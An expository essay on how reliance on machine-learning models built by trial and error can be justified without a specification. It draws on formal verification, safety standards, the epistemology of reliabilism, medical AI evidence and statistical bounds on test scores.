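# Justifying reliance on AI models built by trial and error rather than from a specification

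## What reliance without a specification has to establish

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples. To make a program that reads X-rays or recognises speech, a developer collects past cases labelled with the right answers, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the numbers inside a general-purpose model until its outputs closely match those answers. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Usually nobody has written a specification either, which would state, before the system is built, what it must do for every input it may meet. Developers work by trial and error, trying many variants of data, design and training and keeping those that score best.

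Hospitals, banks and carmakers rely on AI models built by trial and error rather than from a specification. Relying on a model means acting on its outputs, or letting it act, without checking each one. The question of what could justify this is old, because people predicted from past cases long before they had computers. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes how Edmond Halley, in 1693, turned a pastor's records of births and deaths in Breslau into a table of survival by age. The table let him price a life annuity fairly for a buyer of any age without explaining why people die when they do. Insurers have worked this way ever since, so the lack of a theory or a specification is not in itself a reason to refuse to rely on a model. But it does mean that engineers can't justify their reliance the way they usually do for software.

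### A brake controller and a pedestrian detector

*From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (Liu, Backes and colleagues, 2016) describes a system with the usual basis for reliance, a specification. The system is the unit that controls braking and steering on an aircraft's wheels. It has two identical channels, one on standby. In each channel, a command component and a monitor component compute the brake pressure separately, and the unit logs a fault when they disagree. Requirements for such a device can be exact. For example, one press of the button for low automatic braking selects that mode, and a second press returns the unit to manual.

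The team wrote each component's requirements as a contract, which lists assumptions about the inputs and guarantees about the outputs. A tool translated every contract into an "observer", a small program that outputs "true" as long as the contract holds. A model checker then searched all possible executions of the design for one that would make an observer output "false". It found two kinds of flaw, one in the behaviour at the first time step and one in a parameter that marks the active channel. A manual review had missed both. After the engineers corrected the design, the checker proved that it satisfied every contract.

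This is verification, which means checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that a system is fit for its intended use, and the history of the same brake unit shows why engineers distinguish the two. Its specification came out of the investigation of a 1998 accident in which an Airbus A320 lost both its normal and its alternate brakes on landing. Earlier analysts had found that the command and monitor components could differ on whether the pilot had pressed a button, and the remedy was to change the contracts. Proving that the components met the old contracts would not have removed that flaw. The method also doesn't always finish. On a second system, a drug infusion pump, the checker left some properties undecided after twenty minutes.

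Carmakers work in a similar way. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for road-vehicle electronics, recommends formally verifying safety-critical control software against its functional requirements. *Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (2019) describes how to automate this verification for Ford's mass-production controllers.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, a system the team built to make a simulated car brake for pedestrians. Its main requirement looks as precise as any in the aircraft: brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Programmers can handle "imminent", since radar gives distance and speed and the team set the limit at four seconds to impact. "Pedestrian" is harder. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, try to define it and show where the attempt fails.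 An upright object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head is very probably a pedestrian, but this rule leaves out a person in a wheelchair or one whose head is hidden behind a sign. Nearly all pedestrians are under eight feet tall, but so are most dustbins. Even to use the first rule, which is the better one, somebody would have to define "leg" and "arm" for an array of pixels.

Borg and colleagues trained an image-recognition model on examples and set it statistical targets of 93% accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres and a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. A detector that misses the pedestrian in one image out of fifteen meets the miss-rate target, whereas a brake controller that ignored one button press in fifteen would be broken. Because no single image can show that the model has failed such a target, it has to be tested on a collection of images, and the result depends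 on which images are in the collection.

### The development loop

Trial-and-error development goes round a loop:

1. Choose the examples and the design of the model.
2. Train, which means letting the optimisation procedure fit the model to the examples.
3. Score the result on examples that played no part in the fitting.
4. Change something (the data, the design, a setting of the training procedure).
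5. Repeat until the score is good enough or the budget runs out, and keep the best variant.

Practitioners in the 1960s already worked like this, by Hardt and Recht's account, trying one set of features, architectures and optimisation methods after another. The SMIRK developers took their examples from 4,928 scripted scenes with pedestrians and used a published design that struck the best balance of speed and accuracy. After training, they used about 27,800 images they had set aside to choose the confidence level, 0.448, above which the model reports a pedestrian. When a model fails its tests, Salay and Czarnecki recommend that the team ask whether different data, features, settings or another kind of model might fix the failure, and then repeat the process.

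A held-out test, which evaluates a model on cases kept out of training, loses some of its independence each time developers look at the score and then change the model. Those cases then influence the model even though it never trained on them. Borg and colleagues therefore kept three separate collections. Of the eight human figures the simulator offered, three appeared in the development data, two in the developers' own tests, and the last three, including a child and a construction worker, only in the independent test before release.

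Machine-learning practitioners call the images used to choose between variants a "validation set", which has little to do with validation in the engineer's sense. "Verification" can mislead too, because the SMIRK team's "verification data" are a held-out test, and passing it is weaker than verification against a full specification.

What a held-out score means for use depends on the operational profile: the situations a model will meet, with how often each occurs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, make the dependence explicit. Write N(x) for the model's answer to input x, f(x) for the right answer and Op(x) for the probability that x turns up in use. The model's true error is then

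error = Σ Op(x), summed over every x for which N(x) ≠ f(x).

When each output is either correct or incorrect, this equals the probability of failure on a random demand, a standard measure in safety engineering. It can depend heavily on the profile. Suppose a detector errs in 2% of daylight scenes and 30% of scenes at dusk. Its overall error rate is 3.4% for a driver who encounters 5% of scenes at dusk and the rest in daylight, but 10.4% for a driver who encounters 30% at dusk.

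### Why a training set cannot stand in for a specification

Salay and Czarnecki argue against using examples as the specification when nobody can write one, an idea that Bensalem and colleagues quote as the slogan "data is the new specification". Their argument is based on the structure of ISO 26262. The standard assumes that developers start from complete safety requirements, refine them in stages into a design and then code, and check each stage against the one before. An assessor can then trace a line of code back to the hazard it is there to prevent.

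A training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification because it is finite. A specification constrains a possibly infinite set of inputs, including those nobody has thought of, while a training set covers only its own examples, which are not guaranteed to be typical. Dangerous situations are often rare, so even a representative sample may contain few of them, and conditions can change over time so that the sample no longer represents them. Salay and Czarnecki also reject the idea that training is a kind of verification. Training makes the model agree with the examples as far as the design and the algorithm allow, so that agreement is not an independent check.

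They estimated how much of ISO 26262's verification and testing could still apply, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. For software that a person can read but that has no specification, about half of verification and half of testing still applied. For an unreadable model with a specification, almost all of testing still applied, but only about a quarter of verification did. The table has no row for a component that is unreadable and has no specification, which describes most neural networks used for perception. The count is also rough, since it does not show how much each method adds to safety. Still, it is hard to see how a developer could follow the standard as written.

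They first recommend avoiding the problem where possible. "Detect obstacles within ten metres" can be specified and programmed, and a car that stops for every obstacle also stops for every pedestrian. Detecting obstacles can't replace recognising pedestrians when the car must hit one of two obstacles and must identify which is the person. Where the problem can't be avoided, they ask for the strongest partial specification anyone can write, for instance that moving a pedestrian one pixel to the right must not change the answer.

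### What formal proof can cover

Partial specifications suggest a way out through mathematics. A test checks one input, while a proof can cover a whole region of inputs, and researchers have built many tools that prove things about neural networks. The properties take the form "for every input in this region, the output lies in that region". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) cites aircraft collision avoidance as a task where such properties describe what the system is for, because the inputs are physical quantities. For images and text, write Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, functional specifications are "often impractical—if not impossible", and the field has mostly settled for local robustness:

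if ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x′).

Local robustness requires a model to give any input x′ within a small distance ε of a given example x the same answer it gives x. This is useful because a detector that loses a pedestrian when a few pixels change can't be relied on. But a model that misses the pedestrian in x and in every image close to it also satisfies the property. Some versions require the answer to be correct, which fixes this only near examples that someone has already labelled, and most new street scenes will be far from all of those.

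Other obstacles are practical. For the common types of network and property, exact verification is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge. Alberti and colleagues add that the proof is often not about quite the same program as the one in use, because software rescales the inputs before the network receives them and most tools reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. Better tools may shrink these gaps, but they would not supply the missing statement of what the network should do. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) attributes this difficulty to the inputs a network will encounter in operation, which most attempts to define its correctness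 must mention but current query languages cannot express.

### What can take the place of a specification

Bensalem and colleagues observe that engineers of conventional safety-critical software can at least aim for a program with no faults, but that failures of learned models are too easy to find for anyone to expect perfection. A sensible claim about a learned model is therefore about how often and how badly it fails in a given use. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that such a claim is valid only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence. They hold that average accuracy on a benchmark measures what a system can do but does not establish how reliable it is.

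SMIRK has all three. Borg and colleagues defined two failures, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something that is not a person. They judged that a driver can do much about a missed pedestrian, by braking, but almost nothing about ghost braking. The operating conditions are limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at most 70 km/h, with no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian, who is upright. The evidence consists of 34 kinds of document, connected by a written argument called an assurance case. The claim no longer applies if a second pedestrian appears or the system changes. Pan and colleagues treat evidence as tied to an exact configuration, so a new model, data source or tool means testing the affected parts again.

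The triangle lists what a claim needs. It leaves open how anybody gets from a test result to a decision, and an invented case helps with that. A hospital is considering an alarm that reads patients' vital signs and laboratory results and calls a nurse when a patient is about to deteriorate. No doctor can write the rule that separates those who will deteriorate from those who will not, so the vendor built 200 variants, scored each on the same 1,000 past patients and now offers the best. The hospital can define failure (a patient deteriorates with no timely alarm, or the alarm calls a nurse for nothing) and can describe its wards. Its evidence is one score. To rely on the alarm it has to accept five further claims, the steps from test to use:

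1. The score holds for fresh cases of the same kind. The best of 200 variants may owe part of its lead to luck with those 1,000 patients, by an amount that statistical error bounds can limit.
2. Those cases resemble real use. The 1,000 may have come from a teaching hospital that measures blood pressure every hour, while this one does so twice a day. Such a difference between the tested cases and those in use is called distribution shift.
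3. The score measures what the decision depends on. If the vendor counted transfers to intensive care, an alarm that sounds when the staff already know would score well and help nobody.
4. People and systems around the model behave as assumed. Nurses have to answer the alarm, and the laboratory results have to arrive on time.
5. All this still holds months later, after new monitors, new treatments and the vendor's next update.

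The aircraft's brake controller also needs some of this evidence, because its contracts may be the wrong ones, pilots may misuse it and its parts wear out. But the proof settles the first two steps, within the assumptions of the contracts, because when a property holds for every permitted input, it doesn't matter whether the tested cases were lucky or typical. The hospital has no such proof and must find evidence for each step separately. Scoring the alarm on another million patients from the vendor's hospitals would nearly settle the first step but wouldn't help with the other four.

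The fourth step is perhaps the easiest to overlook, because it can fail even when the model is not at fault. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. A language model presents it as current, a technician accepts it, and the repair goes wrong, although no component appears to have failed when examined alone. A trial on the hospital's own wards would test the first four steps together, but it needs patients and time, and somebody has to justify starting it based on weaker evidence.

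## Whether a good track record can justify reliance without understanding

Suppose the hospital runs its alarm for a year and the alarm is right about most patients. One night it alerts a nurse to a man who looks well, and neither she nor the vendor can tell what in his readings set it off. Philosophers disagree about whether the year's record justifies believing the alarm about this man, or whether somebody must also understand how it produced the alert.

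### The demand for transparency

Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know everything in it that bears on whether the result is right. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, describe two ways this happens. The machine may generate and discard its steps too fast for anyone to see them, or a person may see every step but be unable to check them all in a reasonable time. Someone who knows the hardware well can account for every step of a program that prints one line of text, but most scientific simulations are far too long for that. So if a belief is justified only when someone has checked every step behind it, hardly anyone is justified in believing a simulation's results.

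Another difficulty, besides checking, is that with many algorithms nobody can say which variables or data were relevant to a given output (Durán 2025, *Beyond transparency*). Defenders of transparency want to solve this by uncovering the mechanism and linking it to the output. For learned models, the usual tool is a post hoc explanation, in which a second program estimates which parts of the input mattered most. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, a program called LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare that list with what she knows about flu.

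But the list is itself the output of a model. Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, point out that the user then relies on one machine-learning system to explain another and may have reason to doubt both. Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, cites a proof that widely used methods of this kind can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. Oh still thinks scientists can learn from such methods if they choose them for a specific task and validate them. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, in the Hastings Center Report, similarly argues that even an approximate explanation can make a doctor and a model more accurate together. These claims are about what happens when people use the explanations, so they need to be tested. An explanation method therefore needs a track record of its own, and asking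 for explanations leaves open the question of what a track record can justify.

### The reliabilist argument

Reliabilism is a theory of justified belief that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. Applied to opaque models, the argument goes:

1. A belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, that is, a process that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones.
2. People can show that a process is reliable from outside, without following its steps.
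3. So a belief that rests on the output of an opaque model can be justified.

The first premise fits much of ordinary life, since people rightly trust their eyesight without knowing how the retina works. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup that a bad machine made by luck gives no reason to expect another. The record matters as a sign of what the machine tends to do. Durán says that reliability is a propensity to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, not merely a track record. The alarm's good year might have been a year without a flu epidemic, and its reliability would then still be in doubt despite its good record.

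The second premise needs more work. In Goldman's theory the believer does not have to know that the process is reliable, as long as it is. That may be enough for eyesight, but a hospital choosing between two alarms can't act on a fact it has no way of finding out. Durán and Formanek therefore require anyone who cites a test as grounds for trusting a computation to have reasons to think the test is sound, though researchers need not justify each step of the computation. In their example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods segregate starts from randomly placed households. If the random-number generator is faulty, nobody should trust the results, however good the rest of the program is. Each reason then needs further reasons to support it, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends. This may matter less in practice than it seems to, because a hospital can stop asking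 once the remaining doubt is too small to change its decision.

A bigger problem for anyone deciding whether to rely on a model is that a useless one can meet the standard "tends to produce true beliefs". Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, considers a disease that 2% of patients have. A model that never reports the disease is right about 98% of patients but detects no cases. The decision to rely on a model therefore has to depend on how often each kind of error occurs and how much harm it does, which is why Pan and colleagues insist on a definition of failure.

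### What counts as evidence of reliability

Durán and Formanek call their version of the theory computational reliabilism. They developed it for computer simulations and named four sources of evidence:

- Verification and validation. In their field, verification checks that the program solves the equations of the underlying mathematical model correctly, and validation compares the results with measurements.
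- Robustness analysis, which means building several different models of the same thing and looking for results they share. One team simulated an epidemic in Italy in two ways, once person by person and once as flows between regional populations. The simulations agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the regional one infected 5% to 10% more of the population.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, since techniques that work tend to survive and those that fail tend to disappear.
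- Expert knowledge, both of the theory and of what a plausible result looks like.

Durán and Formanek rank verification and validation as strong evidence because these draw on mathematics. They rank expert knowledge on its own as rather weak because experts can be idiosyncratic. The ranking can change with the subject. In climate science, where data for validation are scarce, much of the justification comes from experts. They offer no way to measure how much each source contributes.

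Not all of this applies to models built by trial and error. Developers can verify a simulation against the equations it starts from, but they have nothing comparable for the alarm. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when developers trained them all on the same patients, because the models may have learned the same mistake. The remaining grounds for reliance are mainly validation, past experience with similar models and expert opinion.

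Durán's 2025 version covers machine learning and sorts the evidence that a model is reliable into three types of "reliability indicator", all of which are facts outside the model's inner workings. The first is technical performance, including accuracy, the handling of data and tolerance of new conditions. The second is the model's connection to scientific practice, meaning whether it draws on established concepts and theories and whether subject experts helped to build it. The third, which Durán calls the social construction of reliability, consists of debate, replication and other ways a community comes to accept or reject a result.

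Durán's main case shows why he requires more than good performance. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed convicted criminals or people wanted by the police. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen criminal above a randomly chosen non-criminal, was 0.954. Durán misreads this as meaning that it classified about 95% of faces correctly. To check that the network had not memorised its examples, Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give.

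Durán argues that nobody is justified in believing on this basis that someone is a criminal, however accurate the network is. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and Wu and Zhang did not connect their categories to any theory or evidence about either. He adds that developers can produce a high score just by selecting data and adjusting settings.

Durán's verdict on the network seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with his theory. If a reliable process is one that is right most of the time, and the network were right for 95% of the faces it was used on, then beliefs based on it would count as justified. Denying this, however accurate the network was, would make justification depend on something besides reliability. A more modest reading of the verdict avoids the conflict. On this reading, if a model has no connection with anything known about its subject, there is reason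 to suspect that it will be less accurate on different photographs. Durán himself doubts that this network would stay as accurate on a larger and more diverse set.

A better example is BenevolentAI, a search system that combines research papers, drug data and known relationships between genes and diseases. Early in the pandemic, a team used it to propose baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers objected that the drug could impair the body's defences against viruses and might harm patients whose immune systems were already weak. The team largely agreed. Research continued, and the debate led to a statement of which patients the drug did not suit, which the system's performance alone had not provided. Durán concludes that good performance is necessary but not sufficient. He gives no rule for weighing conflicting indicators, so his account works better as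 a list of what to look for than as a pass-or-fail test for models.

### The comparison with medicines

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has never met the standard of transparency that critics set for machine learning. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the relevant causes, but doctors often lack that understanding. London calls a blanket preference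 for simpler, less accurate models a "lethal prejudice", and he thinks careful testing deserves more trust than an explanation when the causes are poorly understood.

Whether a good track record justifies reliance without understanding depends on how the system was tested. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the drug, so if the treated group does better, the drug is very probably the reason, even if nobody knows how it works. Testing the hospital's alarm on held-out data shows only how often it correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate. A randomised trial could show whether fewer patients die on wards that use it.

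Few medical models have had a trial of this kind. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 5 December 2025, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial (HealthDay, 2026). Only three devices had trials that measured outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The researchers may have missed trials outside the registry they searched. Also, not every device needs a trial like a drug's. Of the cleared devices, 1,059 are for radiology, and a program that measures an organ on a scan may need only a comparison with careful measurement by hand.

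Other evidence is less bleak. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reports that 505 of 903 devices had a clinical performance study when the FDA cleared them. Such a study can show that the output is correct, but not that it helps patients. Recalls have been uncommon. According to the American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, they came early and mostly involved products without clinical validation, but so many products lack it that this pattern is hard to interpret. London's comparison therefore supports relying on opaque models that have passed trials, but gives little support for relying on a model with only a test score. Even a good trial is weaker evidence for a model than for a drug, because the vendor can change the model the following month.

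Doctors' own judgement is also opaque, which supports London's view. They constantly adapt treatments to patients unlike those in the trials, drawing on experience that nobody can inspect, and a model is easier to measure and improve than a doctor's intuition. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) nevertheless defend interpretability against the charge that prioritising it is a lethal prejudice. In an earlier draft of the paper, they argue that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't, and that designers should take this into account. The preference matters in practice because an accurate alarm helps nobody if nurses ignore it. It is also unclear how often interpretability requires giving up accuracy. According to Theunissen and Browning, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that an interpretable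 model could in principle replace any opaque one, and London replies that interpretable models often take far longer to train.

### Which situations the record covers

A process is reliable or unreliable only over some set of situations, and reliabilism has no rule for choosing that set. Suppose the alarm is right for 95% of all patients but only 70% of those on dialysis. A nurse with a dialysis patient would get two different answers about whether the alarm is reliable, depending on which group the nurse considered.

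Durán accepts that algorithms may be only locally reliable, and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. It had a good reputation in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local clinicians. Disagreement with local doctors does not prove that the system was wrong, and journalists have reported that IBM exaggerated its American success. Still, a hospital in Seoul could not rely on the American record. Vandenburgh describes a clearer case, a detector that recognises Covid but mistakes SARS for it. The detector works well where SARS is rare, but where SARS is common its diagnosis is a poor reason to believe that a patient has Covid, even when the patient does.

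The past cases that matter seem to depend on the decision being made. A hospital deciding whether to install the alarm should consider its record on the mix of cases that hospital expects, and a nurse deciding about one patient should consider its record on similar patients. But the more closely the past cases must resemble the patient, the fewer there are, and a record drawn from eleven dialysis patients supports very little.

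### Being right for fragile reasons

Vandenburgh's main objection is that a model can be right for the wrong reasons. For example, a hospital might train a model to detect Covid from chest X-rays, taking healthy cases from one public collection and Covid cases from another. If the images in the two collections differ in how much space they show above the patient's shoulders, the model may learn to use that difference. It would then do very well in tests and perhaps tolerably in practice. Training can produce any of many models with the same score, so the score would not reveal that this one relies on the space above the shoulders.

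He compares believing such a model with reading the time from a stopped clock. Someone who looks at a clock that stopped at 8:14, when it happens to be 8:14, has a true belief and a good reason for it, but does not know the time. Vandenburgh thinks that trusting a model, in the sense of acting on its output without further inquiry, requires knowledge. Knowledge in turn requires what philosophers call safety, meaning that the belief could not easily have been wrong. For a model this means:

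if the model gives the same output in situation w′ as in the actual situation w, and d(w, w′) < ε, then that output is true in w′.

The condition resembles local robustness, the property that formal tools prove about neural networks, except that d measures the distance between situations, not images. If the patient had stood a few centimetres to the left, nearly every pixel would differ, but the situation would hardly have changed. A situation can also be remote when the image is exactly the same, as it would be if a hacker had replaced a healthy patient's X-ray with a copy of a Covid patient's. Nobody has a formula for d, so engineers can't compute safety the way they compute robustness.

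They can look for violations, however. Researchers who studied the Covid detectors used post hoc explanations to find the suspicious regions, then combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from Covid patients' images. The models did worse on these combined images. An explanation can look odd even when the model has no fault, as Vandenburgh shows with a tiny model that reports whether x is 0 or 1. It computes z = x + 0.3xy, where y is an irrelevant input that is also 0 or 1, and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. An explanation would rightly list y as an influence, but the answer is always correct, since z is 0 when x is 0 and at least 1 when x is 1. A model can also be safe without withstanding every possible trick. A hospital that can keep attackers away from its scanner needs less protection than a social network whose users want to fool its model.

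Reliabilists reply that bad reasons matter only if they make a model unreliable in practice. Much of the dispute disappears once they grant that a model has to be reliable in the situations it will actually meet, including future ones. A model that depends on the space above the shoulders in an X-ray will fail when a radiographer changes the routine. Reliabilists therefore also have reason to care about fragile reasons, which are a sign that the model may fail under distribution shift.

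The remaining disagreement shows up in a case that Vandenburgh borrows from legal philosophy. A bus has caused a crash, and the only evidence against the Blue Bus company is that it runs 80% of the city's buses. Blaming the company would be right in four out of five such cases, but most people think a court should not do it. Halley's annuity table also takes only a buyer's age into account, but nobody thinks it is wrong to price annuities that way. The demand for knowledge seems strong when a decision singles somebody out for blame or punishment, and weak when an institution spreads a risk over many people.

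### Whether the indicators reflect habit

If a community decides which indicators count, it may just be approving its own habits. Wu and Zhang, for example, applied checks standard in their field and took the results as scientific proof. Durán concedes that both the indicators and the concepts inside a model depend on a community's values and its culture of building software. A programmer can define health by normal biological measurements, but a community that considers blood transfusions harmful will regard someone who has had one as unhealthy.

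He answers that communities correct themselves. He cites Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. The machine showed its operators cryptic error messages and had no backup safety mechanism, and the disaster changed how programmers work. Outsiders can also challenge a habit, as the critics of baricitinib did. Such correction works when failures are visible. An overdose eventually shows in the patient, but if an employer's model rejects a good applicant, the employer never sees how she would have done the job, so the mistake doesn't appear in the model's record.

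### What institutions owe the people they decide about

Even a model with an excellent record will sometimes be wrong about someone, and that person may want more than an accuracy figure. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contesting a decision that has already gone against one person from justification, which in the paper concerns whether to use a model at all, for everyone it will affect. People often confuse the two. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects the right to contest certain automated decisions and to have a human intervene.

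Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs for which an algorithm took the results of a personality test into account. A lawsuit alleged that those results were irrelevant to the work and led to the rejection of people with certain mental health conditions. The model's overall accuracy would not have answered that complaint. Behm needed to know whether he would have got an interview if he had scored better on the test. Such an answer is called a counterfactual explanation, and software can produce one without examining the model's internal workings. Huang and Grote warn that a single counterfactual may not be enough. A model might reject a non-white woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, but not as a white woman or a non-white man. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of features that the model is forbidden to use.

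Some philosophers oppose a general right to explanation because it would hold algorithms to a higher standard than officials, and because most people lack the statistics to use the explanations. A reliabilist can accept that institutions owe people reasons whether or not these objections succeed, because reliabilism is about when to believe an output. An employer might be justified in believing a prediction and still act wrongly by using it. Huang and Grote think fairness nonetheless depends on reliability, since an unreliable model will almost inevitably be unfair too. A good track record therefore helps make a decision defensible, but it doesn't settle whether a particular applicant has a complaint.

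### Who has to hold the justification

Neither the nurse who answers the alarm nor the patient can audit it. Huang and Grote describe a division of labour in which experts produce the justification through validation, auditing, monitoring and documentation, and everyone else is entitled to assurance that this work is done and meets appropriate standards. The documentation may include the developers' reasons for their choices, as Ratti and Graves propose. Developers and the institutions that use a model therefore bear the burden of proving that it is reliable, while someone who contests a decision has to find the error in it.

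Theunissen and Browning propose what the assurance should contain. They call it an "institutional explanation" because it describes what the people behind a system did, not how the system computes. Clinicians learn from it what the designers wanted to achieve, how medical staff took part, how the developers measured accuracy, where the system works badly and when somebody will check it again. A doctor using a program that detects skin cancer, for example, needs to know that its developers trained it mostly on light skin, but she doesn't need a map of the network.

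Theunissen and Browning apply the idea to a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others, which doctors took for a mistake because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The prediction was accurate because hospitals treated patients with asthma sooner and more intensively, so fewer of them died. The doctors had assumed that the network compared patients who received the same care. Theunissen and Browning argue that a post hoc explanation would not have helped, since it would only have named asthma as the main factor. But it may have helped a little, because seeing asthma named could have prompted somebody to ask why. Answering that question would still have required knowing how hospitals treated patients with asthma, which no analysis of the network alone would have revealed.

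A justification for relying on a model can also go out of date. Early in the pandemic, many hospitals adopted a model from the software company Epic to predict which Covid patients would deteriorate, although nobody had tested it independently. Theunissen and Browning think using it was defensible at first, when the alternatives were hearsay and unreviewed papers. Eight months later, the virus, the patients and the treatments had changed and better evidence was available, so relying on the model without an independent test was no longer reasonable.

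They also describe a woman whose cancer had disappeared after a gruelling course of chemotherapy. A model predicted that another round would make the cancer much less likely to return, and her doctors pressed her to have it. The doctors could not say how the model had been trained, which cancers it handled best or when anyone had last evaluated it. They were relying on the model without having received any assurance that it was reliable. Even with full assurance, she would still have had to weigh the risk of recurrence against the misery of more treatment.

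An institutional explanation usually comes from the institution that wants the system used, and a vendor can describe careful consultation and regular audits whether or not they took place. Theunissen and Browning answer that doctors will believe an accuracy score only if they already trust the people who produced it, much as patients sign consent forms because they trust medicine. That is probably how trust works, but to find out whether its trust is deserved, the hospital needs somebody independent of the vendor to examine the evidence behind the score.

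## What statistics allows a test result to prove

Even if somebody independent confirms the vendor's score, it describes 1,000 past patients, and the hospital cares about future ones. Statisticians can calculate how far the model's performance on future patients is likely to differ from that score, provided that the tested patients are a random sample of the relevant population and the developers finalized the model before scoring it. Trial-and-error development routinely breaks the second condition. How much this matters depends on how many variants the developers tried and, above all, on whether they looked at the scores between attempts.

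### The margin for one model

Give the alarm 1 for each patient it gets right and 0 for each it gets wrong, so that its test score is the average of n such numbers. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how far an average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from its true value:

P(|score − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

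"True accuracy" is the share of patients the alarm would get right across the whole population. To find the margin at 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n).

For n = 1,000 this is √(3.69/2,000), or about 0.043. If the vendor had built only one alarm and it had scored 85%, the hospital could say with 95% confidence that the alarm's true accuracy was between 80.7% and 89.3%.

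The formula contains only the number of patients and the confidence level, so it holds equally for an alarm with three rules and a neural network with billions of parameters. This is why a test can support reliance on a model that nobody understands. But the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients, so reducing it to one percentage point takes about 18,400 patients.

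Hospital data can easily fail to be independent. If 1,000 patients each contribute fifty hourly readings, the vendor has 50,000 readings but far fewer independent cases, because an alarm that misjudges a patient at noon will probably misjudge the same patient at one o'clock. People also tend to misread the 95%. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) points out that guarantees of this kind describe what to expect before anyone draws the sample, and strictly do not apply to the particular result. A hospital that compares 20 vendors should allow for one of the 20 intervals missing the truth, and the vendor with the luckiest sample will look best.

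### Choosing the best of 200 variants

The vendor built 200 alarms and offers the one that did best, which gave luck 200 chances. The simplest way to allow for this is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The chance that any of the 200 scores is off by ε or more is therefore at most 200 times the bound for one model, and the margin becomes

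ε = √(ln(2 × 200/0.05) / 2n) ≈ 0.067.

This margin of 6.7 points holds for all 200 alarms at once, so it holds for the winner. The winner's true accuracy can be at most 13.4 points below that of the alarm that is really best, since the winner's score may be 6.7 points too high and the best alarm's score 6.7 points too low. The margin depends on the number of alarms only through its logarithm, so for a million alarms it would be only 9.4 points.

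Suppose all 200 alarms are truly 80% accurate and make their mistakes independently. Their scores on 1,000 patients will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of about 1.26 points. The highest of 200 such scores is on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the vendor can expect to advertise an accuracy of about 83.5%. The usual statistical interval for a single model with that score, 81.2% to 85.8%, does not contain the true accuracy. The chosen alarm is no more accurate than the other 199, though being right for about 80% of patients may still be good enough for the hospital.

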